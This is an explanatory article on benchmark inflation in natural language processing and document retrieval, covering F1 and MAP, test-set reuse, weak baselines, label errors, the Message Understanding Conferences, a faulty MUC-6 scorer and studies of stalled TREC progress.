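# Benchmark inflation in natural language processing: how small F1 gains on fixed datasets add up to apparent progress

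## F1, test sets and what it means for progress to be inflated

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that deals with human language, including translating, searching and sorting text and extracting facts from it. Researchers measure progress largely with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed dataset and scoring method, and research groups try to beat each other's scores on it, sometimes for decades. For many tasks the score is F1, a number from 0 to 100, and many papers report a gain of a point or less over the best earlier system. Together, these gains look like steady progress. Benchmark inflation is a rise in reported scores that is larger than the improvement researchers find when they compare the same systems under the same conditions or run them on new text.

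*Are We Learning Yet?*, by Liao, Taori and colleagues, defines a benchmark as a dataset and metric that researchers treat as an indicator of progress on some wider task. For example, finding the names in a set of old news articles matters only as evidence of progress on the wider task, because people have already marked those names by hand.

### Three tasks in information extraction

Information extraction turns running text into structured records that fit in a database. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Information Extraction*, imagine an analyst who studies how airline stocks react to fare increases and must collect the increases from news stories. One of their example sentences is "American Airlines, a unit of AMR, immediately matched the move, spokesman Tim Wagner said."

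Named entity recognition means finding each name in a text and giving its type. In this sentence the right answers are American Airlines (organisation), AMR (organisation) and Tim Wagner (person). Relation extraction means finding and classifying the relations between such entities. Here, American Airlines is a subsidiary of AMR, and Wagner works for American Airlines. Event extraction means finding the events in which the entities take part, which here are American's fare increase and Wagner's statement about it. In the preceding sentence of the story, United Airlines raises its fares by $6 a round trip. From the two sentences together, a system can fill in a record with United as the leader, American as the follower and $6 as the amount.

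An information extraction system looks only for kinds of facts that someone has listed beforehand. In one example, NYU's *Information Extraction* turns a short biography into a table of jobs taken and left. The table omits the man's wedding, which the biography also mentions, because weddings were not on the list. Dataset builders therefore have to write guidelines on what counts as an answer. Human annotators apply these guidelines to produce the gold labels, which are the answers treated as correct.

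Evaluators also have to decide when a system's answer matches a gold label. For example, they must decide whether "American" counts as a match for "American Airlines", and whether a subsidiary relation counts if the system finds it but cuts one of the two names short. In some relation datasets, the system is given both names and only has to identify how they are related. In others, it must find the names first, so if it misses "AMR", it also misses the subsidiary relation. Scores from the two set-ups are not comparable, even when both are reported as F1.

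### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a text contains 100 true names and a system returns 95 answers, of which 90 are right. Its precision, the share of its answers that are right, is 90/95, or 94.7%. Its recall, the share of the true names that it found, is 90/100, or 90%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This simplifies to twice the number of right answers, divided by the number of answers plus the number of true names. In the example, that gives 180/195, or 92.3%.

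F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. If a test set contains 100 names and a system returns only one, correctly, its precision is 100% and its recall is 1%. The ordinary average of those figures is 50.5%, but the F1 is about 2%.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, works badly for extraction because most decisions are easy cases with nothing to extract. In TACRED, a relation extraction dataset of 106,264 examples, about 80% are labeled "no relation", according to Jurafsky and Martin. A program that always gave that answer would be about 80% accurate but would never find a relation. Its F1 would be 0, because F1 gives no credit for correct "no relation" answers.

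F1 gains can be converted into numbers of correct answers. If the system in the example gets one more name right while still giving 95 answers, its F1 goes from 92.3 to 93.3. On a test set with 5,000 names, a gain of one point means about fifty more correct names, and a gain of 0.2 means about ten.

### Why researchers should use the test set once

Dataset builders usually split a dataset into three parts. A system learns from the training set. Its developers use the validation set to choose between versions of the system, such as versions trained with different settings, and the test set to compute the score they report. Scoring a system on its own training examples would be pointless, since a lookup table could get all of them right.

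A test score is useful only as an estimate of performance on new text. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) give three conditions that together make the estimate sound: the test examples are independent of the system, they are an independent random sample from a single population, and there are enough of them. A developer who changes the system after seeing its test score and then tests it again on the same examples violates the first condition. Some dependence need not make the estimate useless, but it can widen the margin of error considerably.

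The University of Cambridge's course handout *Dataset splitting* describes a researcher who compares a new method with an existing one on 100 test items. The existing method gets 68% and the new one 64%. The researcher changes a setting and gets 62%, then keeps making changes and reaches 77% on the eighth experiment. If both methods reliably classify 40% of all items and have a 50% chance of being right on each of the rest, both have a true accuracy of 70%, and the apparent improvement would not carry over to new data. Changing the settings only changes which guesses are right. A single run then has about a 5% chance of reaching at least 77%, and eight independent runs have about a 31% chance of reaching it at least once.

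The textbook chapter *Datasets*, by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, quotes a 1973 textbook's warning about "training on the testing data", a mistake that often goes unnoticed until someone collects new samples. It also quotes later advice to keep the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis, and remarks that popular test sets often go through tens of thousands of evaluations. Nothing enforces this rule for public datasets, so everyone is "on the honor system", as Potts tells his students at Stanford.

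Developers of neural networks often use the validation set during training to pick which version of the network to keep. In *We Need to Talk About train-dev-test Splits*, van der Goot (2021) argues that this has pushed people to compare more and more models on the test set, which then "expires" faster. He proposes adding a fourth part, a tuning set, for picking the version, so that the validation set can be used for comparisons again.

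### Five sources of an inflated gain

*Benchmark Inflation* (Haimes, Wenner and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for the difference in percentage points between a model's score on a public benchmark and its score on a holdout set that comes from the same distribution and stays hidden during development. The gap between an older and a newer system matters more for measuring progress. Suppose the two systems score 90 and 92 on the old test set. If they score 82 and 84 on a new one, both scores have dropped by eight points, but the newer system is still two points ahead. If they score 88 and 88.2, the scores have dropped less, but the newer system has lost nearly all of its lead.

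A reported gain can come out too large for at least five reasons, which often occur together.

Tuning on the test set can inflate scores. Suppose a group tries thirty settings of a name finder, each with a true F1 of 90, and reports the one that happened to score 91 on the test set. The same thing can happen across papers, even if no single group is at fault, when later groups copy and build on whatever scored well on that test set before. This is called adaptive overfitting.

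Chance similarly inflates the record even if every group tests only once, provided that journals and conferences publish only the successes. Scores vary because training involves random choices, fixed by a number called the random seed, and because a test set is a finite sample. Suppose twenty groups try new ideas that have no effect. Their systems' true score is 90 points, equal to the current record, and their measured scores vary with a standard deviation of half a point. The unlucky groups drop the project, while the luckiest scores on average about 0.9 points above the record and publishes a paper. Another twenty groups with equally useless ideas would raise the expected record by only 0.15 points more, so gains from luck alone soon level off, and a long, steady rise must have some other cause as well.

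A gain looks larger than it is when the baseline, the earlier or simpler system that a new one is compared with, is weak or scored differently. Suppose an old system has a published score of 88 but would have reached 90.5 with the weeks of tuning that the new system received. If the new system scores 91, its paper reports a gain of 3 points where a fair comparison gives 0.5. Different scoring rules can inflate a gain even when both systems were tuned equally. Suppose two relation extractors each return 95 answers for 100 true relations, and each gets 80 right under a lenient rule for matching names and 75 right under a strict one. Both systems then have an F1 of 82.1 under the lenient rule and 76.9 under the strict rule. A paper that compares the new system's lenient score with the old system's strict one reports a gain of about 5 points between two equally good systems.

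When gold labels are wrong, a system can raise its score by repeating the annotators' mistakes. For example, a test set might contain 100 names, five of them labeled with the wrong type because the annotators marked "Chicago" as a place in sports reports where it means the team. Two systems each find all 100 names and give the right type to 90 of the 95 names with correct labels. The older system also types the other five correctly, but these count as errors. The newer one has learned the annotators' mistake from the training data, so it repeats three of the five wrong labels and types the other two names correctly. It scores 93 to the older system's 90, but with corrected labels it would score 92 to the older system's 95. Label errors can also hide progress, since a perfect system would score only 95 on this test set.

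The last source of inflation is a gain that is real on text like the benchmark's but does not carry over to other text. Suppose a name finder is trained and tested on newspaper articles from a single year, in which the same politicians and football clubs keep coming up. A new version remembers those names better and raises the F1 score from 90 to 93, but both versions score 84 on articles from ten years later. The gain involved no tuning, and the new version is better on news from that year, but it is not better at finding names in general. Liao and colleagues treat such failures as a matter of external validity, meaning the relation between a benchmark and the wider task. They treat tuning and poor baselines as a matter of internal validity, meaning the soundness of the measurement on the benchmark itself.

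### Which check exposes which source

These explanations make different predictions, so it is possible to test them separately.

| Source | Check | What happens to the gain if the source is at work |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning on the test set | A fresh test set of the same kind | It shrinks, most of all for systems with the most tuning behind them |
| Chance with selective publication | A fresh test set of the same kind | It shrinks, because the luck does not repeat |
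| Weak or mismatched baseline | A rerun of both systems on the old test set, with equal tuning and one scoring rule | It shrinks although the text and labels are unchanged |
| Wrong gold labels | Relabelling the old test set | It shrinks or reverses although the systems' answers are unchanged |
| No carry-over to new text | Text from another period or source | It survives on fresh text of the same kind and shrinks on the other text |

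Scores on a fresh test set alone are not enough to separate the effect of tuning from luck. Retraining the published system with new random seeds and scoring it on the old test set helps, because this removes the luck of a single training run but keeps the effect of the tuned settings.

The harder problem is the phrase "of the same kind". Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, write the difference between a system's error on an old test set S and on a new test set S′ as a sum of three parts. D is the population behind the old set, D′ the population behind the new one, and L the error:

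L(S) − L(S′) = (L(S) − L(D)) + (L(D) − L(D′)) + (L(D′) − L(S′))

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the amount by which fitting the system to the old test set has raised its score. The second is the distribution gap, which appears if the new text is harder or easier than the old. The third is ordinary sampling error, which is small when the test set is large. With 10,000 items, by their calculation, an accuracy figure is uncertain by at most about one point either way. For a single system we can measure only the left-hand side, so a drop of four points could come entirely from tuning or entirely from slightly harder text.

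Recht and colleagues get more evidence by testing many systems of different ages. Later systems have had more opportunity to adapt to the old test set, so if adaptation causes the drop in scores, theirs should fall more on the new set than those of earlier systems. Haimes and colleagues instead try to ensure that the new set matches the old. They check whether systems that predate the benchmark score equally on both, whether the sentences are equally similar in meaning, and whether a trained classifier or human readers can tell the sets apart. Even if the new set passes these tests, it may still differ from the old one in ways they didn't detect, especially if the samples are small.

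Retests also tend to combine several checks. Anyone who runs two systems on new text will normally score both by the same rule, which removes any mismatch in scoring along with any effect of tuning. Measuring how much each source contributed requires changing one thing at a time. Suppose a paper reports 93.0 for its new system and 90.0 for an old one, a gain of 3.0 points. With equal tuning and the same scoring rule, the old system reaches 91.0 on the old test set, which reduces the gain to 2.0. Correcting the labels reduces it to 1.8. On fresh articles from the same source and period the gain is 1.0, and on articles from ten years later it is 0.9. The new system is still better than the old one, but by about a third of the reported gain.

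## Blind tests at the Message Understanding Conferences, 1987 to 2001

Information extraction took shape in the Message Understanding Conferences (MUC), a series of US government evaluations that tested systems on unseen text in every round. US Navy laboratories organised all seven between 1987 and 1998, with support from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Grishman and Sundheim describe the procedure in *Message Understanding Conference*. Each group received sample messages and instructions on what to extract, and built a system. Shortly before the conference, it received the test messages and had to run its system on them without changing it. Only groups that took the test could attend.

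### From demonstrations to scored tests

*Evaluating Message Understanding Systems* (Chinchor, Lewis and Hirschman, 1993) reports that before 1987, developers usually debugged a system on a set of examples, some of which they had made up, and had no notion of a "blind test". The first conference, in May 1987, had no set task or scoring. Six groups demonstrated their systems on naval reports of ship sightings and engagements. The organisers then handed out two new messages, and the groups reported what they had to do to make their systems handle them.

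In 1989 eight groups trained their systems on 105 naval messages and ran them on 20 new ones, first blind and then again after fixing the systems. Just before the conference they took a second blind test on five more messages. Only this second test, a very small sample, could show whether the fixes helped with other text. The groups also scored their own output by hand and differed substantially in what they counted as right.

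The third round, MUC-3, took place in May 1991 with 15 systems and a new subject, terrorist attacks in Latin America. The organisers supplied a scoring program and 1,300 training messages, and set aside three test sets of about 100 messages each. They used one for a rehearsal and one for the official test, and kept the last for MUC-4 a year later.

### Filling a template

Systems had to fill in a template, a form with 18 slots, for each relevant attack. One MUC-3 test message, a television report from Bogotá dated 7 September 1989, describes violence in Medellín, including an attack on a bank the night before, dynamite thrown at a police station and a bomb in a fast-food restaurant. The correct output is two templates, because the guidelines treated attacks on the police as guerrilla warfare rather than terrorism. The template for the bank contains little more than the date, the place, the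 target and "some damage". The one for the restaurant also gives the perpetrators ("two men"), the type of target (commercial) and the number of people targeted, which is 36. The report doesn't state that number, so a system had to add the one injured policeman to the 35 people who had left the building in time.

The scoring program compared each slot with an answer key and gave half credit for a partial match. The best group of systems had a recall of 40–50% and a precision of 55–65%. To see how well people agreed, two evaluators at the Navy centre spent several days filling in templates for the same 100 messages. One of them settled the final key, and the other had 87% recall and 91% precision when measured against it. These figures are inflated because the two had decided together beforehand which attacks needed a template.

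### Testing whether differences were due to chance

With only 100 test messages, one system might beat another by luck. Chinchor and colleagues checked this with a method called approximate randomization. It estimates how often a gap as large as the observed one would appear if the two systems were interchangeable. For each pair of systems, they took these steps:

1. Compute the difference in recall between the two systems, ignoring its sign.
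2. Flip a simulated coin for each of the 100 messages. On heads, swap the two systems' results for that message.
3. Add up the results of the two mixed systems and compute the difference in recall between them.
4. Repeat this 9,999 times and count the shuffles, n, in which the difference is at least as large as the original one.
5. Compute the p-value, (n + 1) / (9,999 + 1).

They then did the same for precision. A low p-value means that shuffling rarely produces a gap that large, so chance is a poor explanation for it.

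In one of their examples, system A gets 15 of 20 answers right on each of 50 relevant messages, for a precision of 75%. System B does the same except on one message, where it gets none right, so its precision is 73.5%. Every shuffle leaves the bad message in one of the two mixed systems, so the gap is always 1.5 points. The p-value is therefore 1, and the difference is not statistically significant. System C gets 18 of 20 right on every message. A shuffle of A and C reproduces the full gap only if all 50 coins land the same way, so the p-value is close to zero.

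The 15 systems made 105 pairs, and testing each pair on recall and on precision gave 210 comparisons. Chinchor and colleagues found 126 of them significant at the 0.01 level, where chance alone would produce about two. Thirty-three pairs differed significantly on both measures, 60 on one and 12 on neither. The researchers also warned that no fixed number of points makes a difference significant. A gap built up steadily over many messages is better evidence than an equal gap that comes from a few.

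The method treats the messages as independent, but they were not entirely independent. Of the 128 filled templates in the answer key, at least 30 described the same real event as another template. If systems tend to succeed or fail on all the templates for an event together, the test set was effectively smaller than it looked, and some of the significant differences may have been due to chance.

### Overlap with the training messages

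Some events appeared in both the training and test messages, because the organisers had split the collection without regard to date or event. The word "Jesuits" was a very good predictor of murder because so many articles described one attack. Scores on this test set may therefore have been higher than the same systems would have reached in daily use, even though nobody had seen the test messages.

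At MUC-4, in June 1992, the organisers checked whether developers had fitted their systems too closely to the events of one period. They tested the systems on messages from the same period as the training data and also on 100 messages from up to two years earlier. The scores on the two sets largely agreed, which suggests that developers had not overfitted in this way.

MUC-4 also gave an unusually clean measurement of progress, because the subject stayed the same and both years' tests were blind. The organisers converted the 1991 output of the returning systems to the new format and scored it by the 1992 rules. All but one of these systems did better in 1992, typically by ten points of F1, and two gained at least twenty. Sundheim and Chinchor's *Survey of the Message Understanding Conferences* describes the new messages as relatively difficult. Tuning on the test set, a change of scoring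 rule and an easier test therefore cannot explain the gain. However, it was measured only on news about terrorism in Latin America, which most of these groups had now worked on for more than a year.

### When F1 became the headline score

F1 became the headline score at MUC-4. The published histories disagree slightly about what came before. Grishman and Sundheim credit the 1989 round with working out recall and precision, while Chinchor and colleagues call its scoring ad hoc and say that MUC-3 adopted the two measures from document retrieval. Neither history has F1 in use before 1992. The general formula, known as the F-measure, is

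F = (β² + 1) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

where β is the importance of recall relative to precision. With β = 1 it gives F1. Chinchor and Sundheim, in *MUC-5 Evaluation Metrics*, explain that researchers and programme managers had wanted a single number for ranking systems.

In 1993 the organisers demoted F1 again. At MUC-5 the official score was an error rate. It was the number of wrong, missing and superfluous answers, with each partial match counted as half an error, divided by the total number of answers of all kinds. Chinchor and Sundheim give three reasons for the change. First, F1 had become "the one metric of focus" and was drawing attention away from recall and precision, which at least showed whether a system tended to miss things or to invent them. Second, a wrong value in a slot lowered both recall and precision, so neither showed how many errors were of this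 kind. Third, with some systems near 50%, the organisers wanted developers to look at the remaining errors.

The choice of measure could matter in principle. In one invented example, two systems both have an error rate of 73%, but one has an F1 of about 30 and the other about 37, because a wrong value counts twice in F1 and once in the error rate. In the MUC-5 results, the two measures ranked the systems identically, though four more pairs of systems differed significantly by error rate than by F1. By MUC-6, in 1995, the results tables again listed systems in order of F1, with the error rate beside it.

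### Best scores and human agreement

*MUC/MET Evaluation Trends* (Chinchor) gives the best result on the full template task in each round, and *Overview of Results of the MUC-6 Evaluation* (Sundheim) gives more exact figures for MUC-5 and MUC-6. The table covers the English-language tasks.

| Round | Subject | Best system | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUC-3, 1991 | Terrorism | Recall up to 50%, precision up to 70% | 87% recall, 91% precision |
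| MUC-4, 1992 | Terrorism | F1 just under 56 | At least 80% |
| MUC-5, 1993 | Joint ventures | F1 52.75 | 82% recall, 84% precision (best analyst) |
| MUC-5, 1993 | Microchip production | F1 49.18 | At least 80% |
| MUC-6, 1995 | Changes of company managers | F1 56.40 | About 83% |
| MUC-7, 1998 | Rocket and missile launches | F1 just under 51 | At least 80% |

The scores levelled off from 1992 on, with the best English result staying between 49 and 57, some 25 to 30 points below human agreement. Chinchor notes that no system in any language got above the mid-60s. It is harder to say whether the technology also levelled off, because the task kept changing. The joint venture templates of MUC-5 had 47 slots, about twice as many as those of MUC-4, and most groups spent six months preparing for them. At MUC-6 the organisers revealed the subject only a month before the test. Groups had put great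 effort for years into fitting their systems to a single subject, and the organisers wanted to encourage systems that could move quickly to a new one. Systems reached the old scores with only a month of preparation, an improvement that F1 did not measure.

Small differences between rounds also mean little. Sundheim reports that in the MUC-6 results, even a 15-point gap between two systems might not be statistically significant, and that the test could not clearly distinguish more than two ranks. Grishman and Sundheim suspected that most groups had solved the same easy problems and were stuck on the same hard ones.

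Results were very different for named entity recognition, which MUC-6 introduced as a separate task. The best system had an F1 of 96.42, against 96.68 for agreement between two human annotators. But the test set was only 30 *Wall Street Journal* articles, and capital letters made many of the names easy to find. When the winning group ran its system on the same articles in upper case, its F1 fell by almost ten points. At MUC-7, which used articles from another news service, the best F1 was just under 94.

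### A scorer that rewarded the wrong changes

Fresh test messages protect against tuning on the test set, but not against a fault in the scoring program. *The Need for Accurate Alignment in Natural Language System Evaluation* (Kehler, Appelt and Bear, 2001) describes such a fault in the MUC-6 scorer. The three had spent thirteen and a half months at the research institute SRI improving the FASTUS system on the MUC-6 task. They made many small changes and used the scorer's feedback on 100 development articles to decide which to keep. They discovered only afterwards how often that feedback could mislead.

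An article may report several events, so the scorer had to match the system's templates to those in the key before it could compare slots. It could pair two templates of the same type if they shared at least one slot value. It paired those with the most shared values first and broke ties arbitrarily. The rule was deliberately lenient because no single slot reliably identifies an event.

One development article reports that Julian Mounter has resigned as chief executive of Star TV. In an example from Kehler and colleagues, the system missed this and instead extracted an event that never happened, in which Rupert Murdoch becomes chief executive of News Corp. This output deserves a score of zero, but the scorer paired its templates with those in the key because both events involve a chief executive, a company and a "Mr.", and in both it is unclear whether the person is already in the job. The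 scorer then also gave credit for the four links between templates, such as the link from the event to the company. With 8 of its 13 answers counted as right and 15 answers in the key, the system got an F1 of 57.1. Output that correctly named Mounter and Star TV, but had him taking up the job instead of leaving it, got the same score.

To replace the false event with a partly correct version of the true one, a developer needs one rule to find the Mounter event and another to block the Murdoch event.

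| Events in the system's output | F1 from the MUC-6 scorer |
|---|---|
| False event only (the starting point) | 57.1 |
| Both events | 45.0 |
| Neither event | 0 |
| True event only | 66.7 |

Each of the two changes is an improvement, and together they raise F1 by almost ten points, but either one alone lowers it. A developer or learning program that tries one change at a time and keeps only those that raise F1 will reject both and be left with the false event.

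To find out how common this was, Kehler and colleagues rescored 53 saved versions of their system with a stricter rule. It no longer paired templates merely because they agreed on a slot with few possible values, such as organisation type, which was "company" in 115 of 117 cases. It still gave some undeserved credit. The Murdoch event, for instance, kept an F1 of 14.3 because both posts were "CEO".

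On the full set of 100 articles, every version scored lower under the stricter rule, by 3.29 points on average. The original scorer's error varied from 2.09 to 4.97 points rather than staying constant, so it could hide or reverse a small gain. The two rules ranked 90 of the 1,378 possible pairs of versions (6.5%) differently. In the most extreme case, the score fell from 56.74 to 55.48 under the original scorer but rose from 51.84 to 53.13 under the stricter rule. Most progress at that stage of development came from small steps, so a developer would almost certainly have discarded this improvement.

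The effect was much larger on single articles. For 42 of the 53 articles that reported a relevant event, the two rules ranked at least one pair of versions differently. In one article, an improvement of 17 points under one rule was a loss of 8 under the other.

These figures come from one system, and many of the 1,378 pairs compare versions that were months apart, so the 6.5% does not measure how often day-to-day decisions went wrong. Kehler and colleagues did not think the fault had compromised MUC-6 or greatly affected its rankings. But the blind test could not have exposed it, because the official results came from the same scorer. Chinchor had already acknowledged the pairing problem in her review of the evaluations, and planned much simpler templates for later evaluations.

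### From fresh tests to fixed datasets

New tests required a lot of work from both developers and organisers. The typical group had put 10 to 11 person-months into MUC-3, and afterwards the developers did not want to take another year to adapt their systems to a new subject. The organisers had to collect new messages and write new answer keys for each test. They released the old material, and by the end of the series the annotated texts and the scoring software were in the public domain.

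Later research relied largely on public datasets of this kind, such as CoNLL-2003 for names and ACE 2005 for relations and events. With a fixed dataset, a group can test a new idea at any time and compare the result with those published a decade earlier, which was rarely possible with the changing MUC tasks. The group can also look at the test answers and run the test as often as it likes.

In 1991, Hirschman proposed a way to measure how much of a system's improvement was specific to the texts its developers had studied, as Chinchor and colleagues recount. Developers would run their systems on two unseen test sets, spend a few days improving them using only one of the sets, and then run them on both again. If scores rose much more on the set they had studied than on the other, most of the fixes worked only for that text. This comparison requires a second test set that developers have not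 seen, so it can't be made with a single public test set.

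## Document retrieval: reported gains that did not add up, 1998 to 2019

Document retrieval means ranking the documents in a collection by how well they answer a query. Researchers kept running yearly blind tests after MUC ended, but they also reused the old test material for their own papers. In 2009 a group at the University of Melbourne compared a decade of these published scores. Dozens of papers had reported gains, yet scores were no higher overall in 2008 than in 1998.

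### TREC collections and average precision

The blind tests took place at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises. *Improvements to BM25 and Language Models Examined* (Trotman, Puurula and Burgess) describes the procedure. All groups get the same documents and the same queries, known as topics. Each group's system returns a ranked list of documents for every topic, and these lists together are called a run. NIST pools the top documents from all the runs and has experts judge which are relevant. Anyone can then use the documents, topics and judgments to score a new system.

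The usual score is mean average precision (MAP), which runs from 0 to 1. For one topic, average precision is calculated by taking the precision down to the rank of each relevant document retrieved, adding these values, and dividing by the number of relevant documents known for the topic. If there are four relevant documents and a system puts three of them at ranks 1, 3 and 10 but misses the fourth, the precision values are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/10, so the average precision is (1 + 0.67 + 0.3) / 4, or 0.49. MAP is the mean of average precision over all topics.

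### A decade of before-and-after scores

In *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (2009), Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues reviewed the papers from two leading conferences, SIGIR (1998–2008) and CIKM (2004–2008). They recorded the baseline and improved scores in the 106 papers that reported results on TREC collections. A workshop version of the study, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, counts 108 papers, 90 of them mainly about improving rankings.

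Neither the baselines nor the improved scores rose over the decade. Most stayed within the range of the better half of the original TREC runs, and many of the results published in 2008 were below the median run of ten years earlier. Only three papers reported a higher score than the best automatic run submitted to TREC for the same collection. That run is a hard target because, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, the best of many runs owes something to luck. But later researchers could spend years studying the relevance judgments, which the original groups had not seen when they submitted their runs.

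Pooling may have hidden some progress. If a new system finds a relevant document that none of the original runs ranked highly, nobody has judged the document and the system gets no credit for it. However, the same survey did find progress in topic distillation, a web search task from TREC 2003, where published scores kept rising.

The Melbourne group also checked whether the systems submitted to TREC itself had improved. Scores from different years are not directly comparable, because topics vary in difficulty. In *Has Adhoc Retrieval Improved Since 1994?*, Armstrong and colleagues therefore ran five public search engines, in 17 configurations, on nine collections from 1994 to 2005, and used the resulting scores as a baseline for the original runs. By this measure, neither the median nor the top submissions had improved overall.

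An invented example shows how so many gains can leave the record unchanged. The best known system for a collection scores 0.26. Ten papers each add one new idea to a plain system that scores 0.20 and raise its score to 0.22, a gain of 10%. If the ideas could be combined and each kept its full effect, the gains would compound to raise the score from 0.20 to 0.52. But each paper tests its idea alone, so none of the ten systems scores above 0.22 and the record stays at 0.26.

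All ten gains in this example could be statistically significant, because a significance test covers only the comparison in the paper, and a plain system is easier to improve than the best one. In the survey, baselines were often below the median TREC run, although stronger ones were freely available. On the TREC 7 collection, the public search engine Terrier had a MAP of 0.248, and only four of the results published since its release in 2005 were better. Papers were also difficult to compare with each other because researchers had cut and combined 11 basic collections into 83 different ones.

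Many papers did not report a significance test. Sakai's review, *Statistical Significance, Power, and Sample Sizes*, cites an earlier count in which only 12 of 26 SIGIR papers from 2003 and 2004 did. Sakai calculates that an experiment needs about 300 topics to have an 80% chance of detecting a MAP difference of 0.05, but many experiments used 50. Small experiments miss many real gains, and the size of the gains that do reach significance tends to be overestimated. Testing has remained inconsistent. *Why Most Published Findings at SIGIR Are (Probably) False* (2025) reports on a sample of 64 SIGIR papers, 63 of which made several comparisons. Of these, 25 used significance tests, and only 8% of the 25 corrected for the number of comparisons.

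### Testing whether gains add up

The ten ideas in the example might still be valuable if combined, depending partly on how much they overlap. Stemming, for example, cuts words to a common stem, so that a search for "accidents" also finds "accident". Query expansion adds related words to the query, and one of them may be "accident". Each technique helps a plain system, but a system that already uses one has less to gain from the other.

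Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a single search engine, Indri, by switching on and off standard techniques such as stemming, query expansion, phrase matching and the removal of very common words. *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* (Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues, 2016) reports that the gains in this experiment were additive on average but not in every case, and that the benefit of each technique depended on which others were on. The experiment therefore shows that a technique that improves a weak baseline may not improve a strong one. Later papers often overstate this result by citing it as proof that gains do not add up.

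Kharazmi and colleagues repeated the test with newer techniques and many more baselines. Nine of the techniques diversify search results, so that the first page for an ambiguous query covers several of its meanings. After dropping the worst quarter of submissions, they applied each of the nine to 71 runs from the TREC web track of 2009–2011 and grouped the runs by their original score. The most successful technique used TREC's own list of each query's meanings, which a real search engine would not have. It significantly improved 95% of the weak runs, 69% of the medium ones and 30% of the strong ones. Most of the other techniques improved none of the strong runs, and several often made them significantly worse.

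Kharazmi and colleagues checked whether the strong runs were already too diverse to improve. They used the relevance judgments to put each run's top 100 documents in the best possible order. These ideal rankings scored on average 24% higher than the diversified ones, for strong runs as well as weak ones, so there was still room for improvement.

Kharazmi and colleagues found the same pattern in another group's results for searching short social media posts. The technique raised the scores of thirty runs by 5% on average, but the significant gains were all on weaker runs. They concluded that additivity "almost never occurred" across the 101 baselines. This may be too pessimistic for diversification, where Akcay and colleagues later found additive gains after tuning the techniques better. Gains can therefore also fail to add up because the new technique is poorly tuned.

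### Disputes over the plateau

Kharazmi and colleagues also argued that readers had drawn too strong a conclusion from the 2009 survey. A TREC topic has a title of a few words, a one-sentence description and a longer narrative, and a system that uses all three has more information than one that uses only the title. The best TREC runs had usually used all three, while many later papers used only titles. On every collection, more than one published result beat the best title-only TREC run, and on two collections most did. Weak baselines were still common, but the claim that nothing had improved was too strong.

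Another explanation for the plateau was that ranking formulas had little left to gain. By 1994 researchers had BM25, which became the standard baseline. It gives each document a score by adding up, over the words in the query,

log(N / df) × (k₁ + 1) × tf / (tf + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / L̄))

Here N is the number of documents in the collection, df the number that contain the word, and tf the number of times it occurs in this document. L is the document's length and L̄ the average length. Rare words count for more, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and long documents need more matches to reach the same score. The setting k₁ controls how much repetition matters, and b controls how much length matters.

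Trotman and Keeler, in *Ad Hoc IR*, compared BM25 with human assessors. They used collections where a second assessor had rejudged some of the topics. They treated the documents the second assessor marked relevant as a search result and scored it against the first assessor's judgments. Since the second assessor had not ranked the documents, they averaged the score over 10,000 random orders. BM25 often scored within the range of possible human scores and sometimes above their average. Trotman and Keeler concluded that there was very little room for improvement.

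Trotman and Keeler's evidence for a ceiling was thin. Some comparisons used only four or five topics, and on one collection, TREC 4, the assessors did much better than BM25, which Trotman and Keeler attributed to how the documents had been selected. A system can also beat a person's unordered list by putting the clearest matches first. Kharazmi and colleagues point to an experiment in which ideally chosen query words nearly doubled a baseline system's MAP. The experiment used the correct answers, so no real system could have done this, but it shows that far better rankings were possible.

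There is better evidence that new formulas of the same kind brought little improvement. Trotman, Puurula and Burgess compared nine ranking functions, most of which earlier papers had presented as improvements. They tuned all nine, including the baseline, BM25, on one collection and tested them on others. The differences were very small, and no function was clearly the best. Tuning BM25 in the same way as its rivals removed most of the reported gains.

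Results from the European evaluation campaign CLEF were more encouraging. Ferro and Silvello, in *CLEF 2000*, rescaled the scores of systems submitted from 2000 to 2009 to compare different years. They report a general but unsteady rise in monolingual retrieval, where query and documents are in the same language. But their figures show no noticeable overall rise in the median score for any of the five languages whose tasks began in 2000 or 2001, and the Dutch median fell from 0.53 to 0.47 in two years. Ferro and Silvello suggest that developers of newer systems often tried out new methods, which somewhat lowered their scores. The best systems for searches across two languages were often among the latest, which Ferro and Silvello attribute to better linguistic resources.

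In the early years of TREC, the developers of the SMART retrieval system ran eight versions of it on the topics from each of the first eight conferences and found that its performance had doubled in eight years. The comparison covers only one system, but neither easier topics nor a weak rival can explain the gain.

### Neural ranking models on an old test

In the 2010s many researchers turned to neural networks for ranking and again reported gains. *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (Lin, 2018) argued that some of these gains were illusory. Lin took two recent papers, which he did not name, and reran their comparisons against older methods on Robust04, a collection of news articles with 249 usable topics from the TREC 2004 Robust Track.

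Lin's main baseline was BM25 with RM3, a form of query expansion. The system runs the query once, assumes that the top documents are relevant, adds characteristic words from them to the query and searches again. Lin chose from a large grid of settings using one part of the topics and scored the result on another, with the same splits as the two papers, so his baseline was not tuned on the topics used to score it. He tuned BM25 and RM3 in two ways, one after the other and together, which is why the table gives ranges.

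| Average precision on Robust04 | Paper 1 | Paper 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best baseline in the paper | 0.287 | 0.250 |
| Best neural model in the paper | 0.297 | 0.272 |
| BM25 with RM3, tuned by Lin | 0.295–0.297 | 0.296–0.299 |

The gain in Paper 1 disappears, and the neural model in Paper 2 scores well below a method available since 2004. Lin noted that Paper 2 used Robust04 only as a side experiment and that its model improved on earlier neural models. He had also picked both papers as examples, so they could not show how common the problem was. He thought the main cause was that researchers put less effort into tuning baselines than into their own methods, since a better baseline shrinks their own gain, and that the pressure to publish encourages this.

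Lin cited natural language processing as a better example. Researchers usually copied the table of best results from an earlier paper and added their own, so they could not simply leave out a strong competing result. But later audits of relation extraction found that copied tables may mix scores calculated under different rules.

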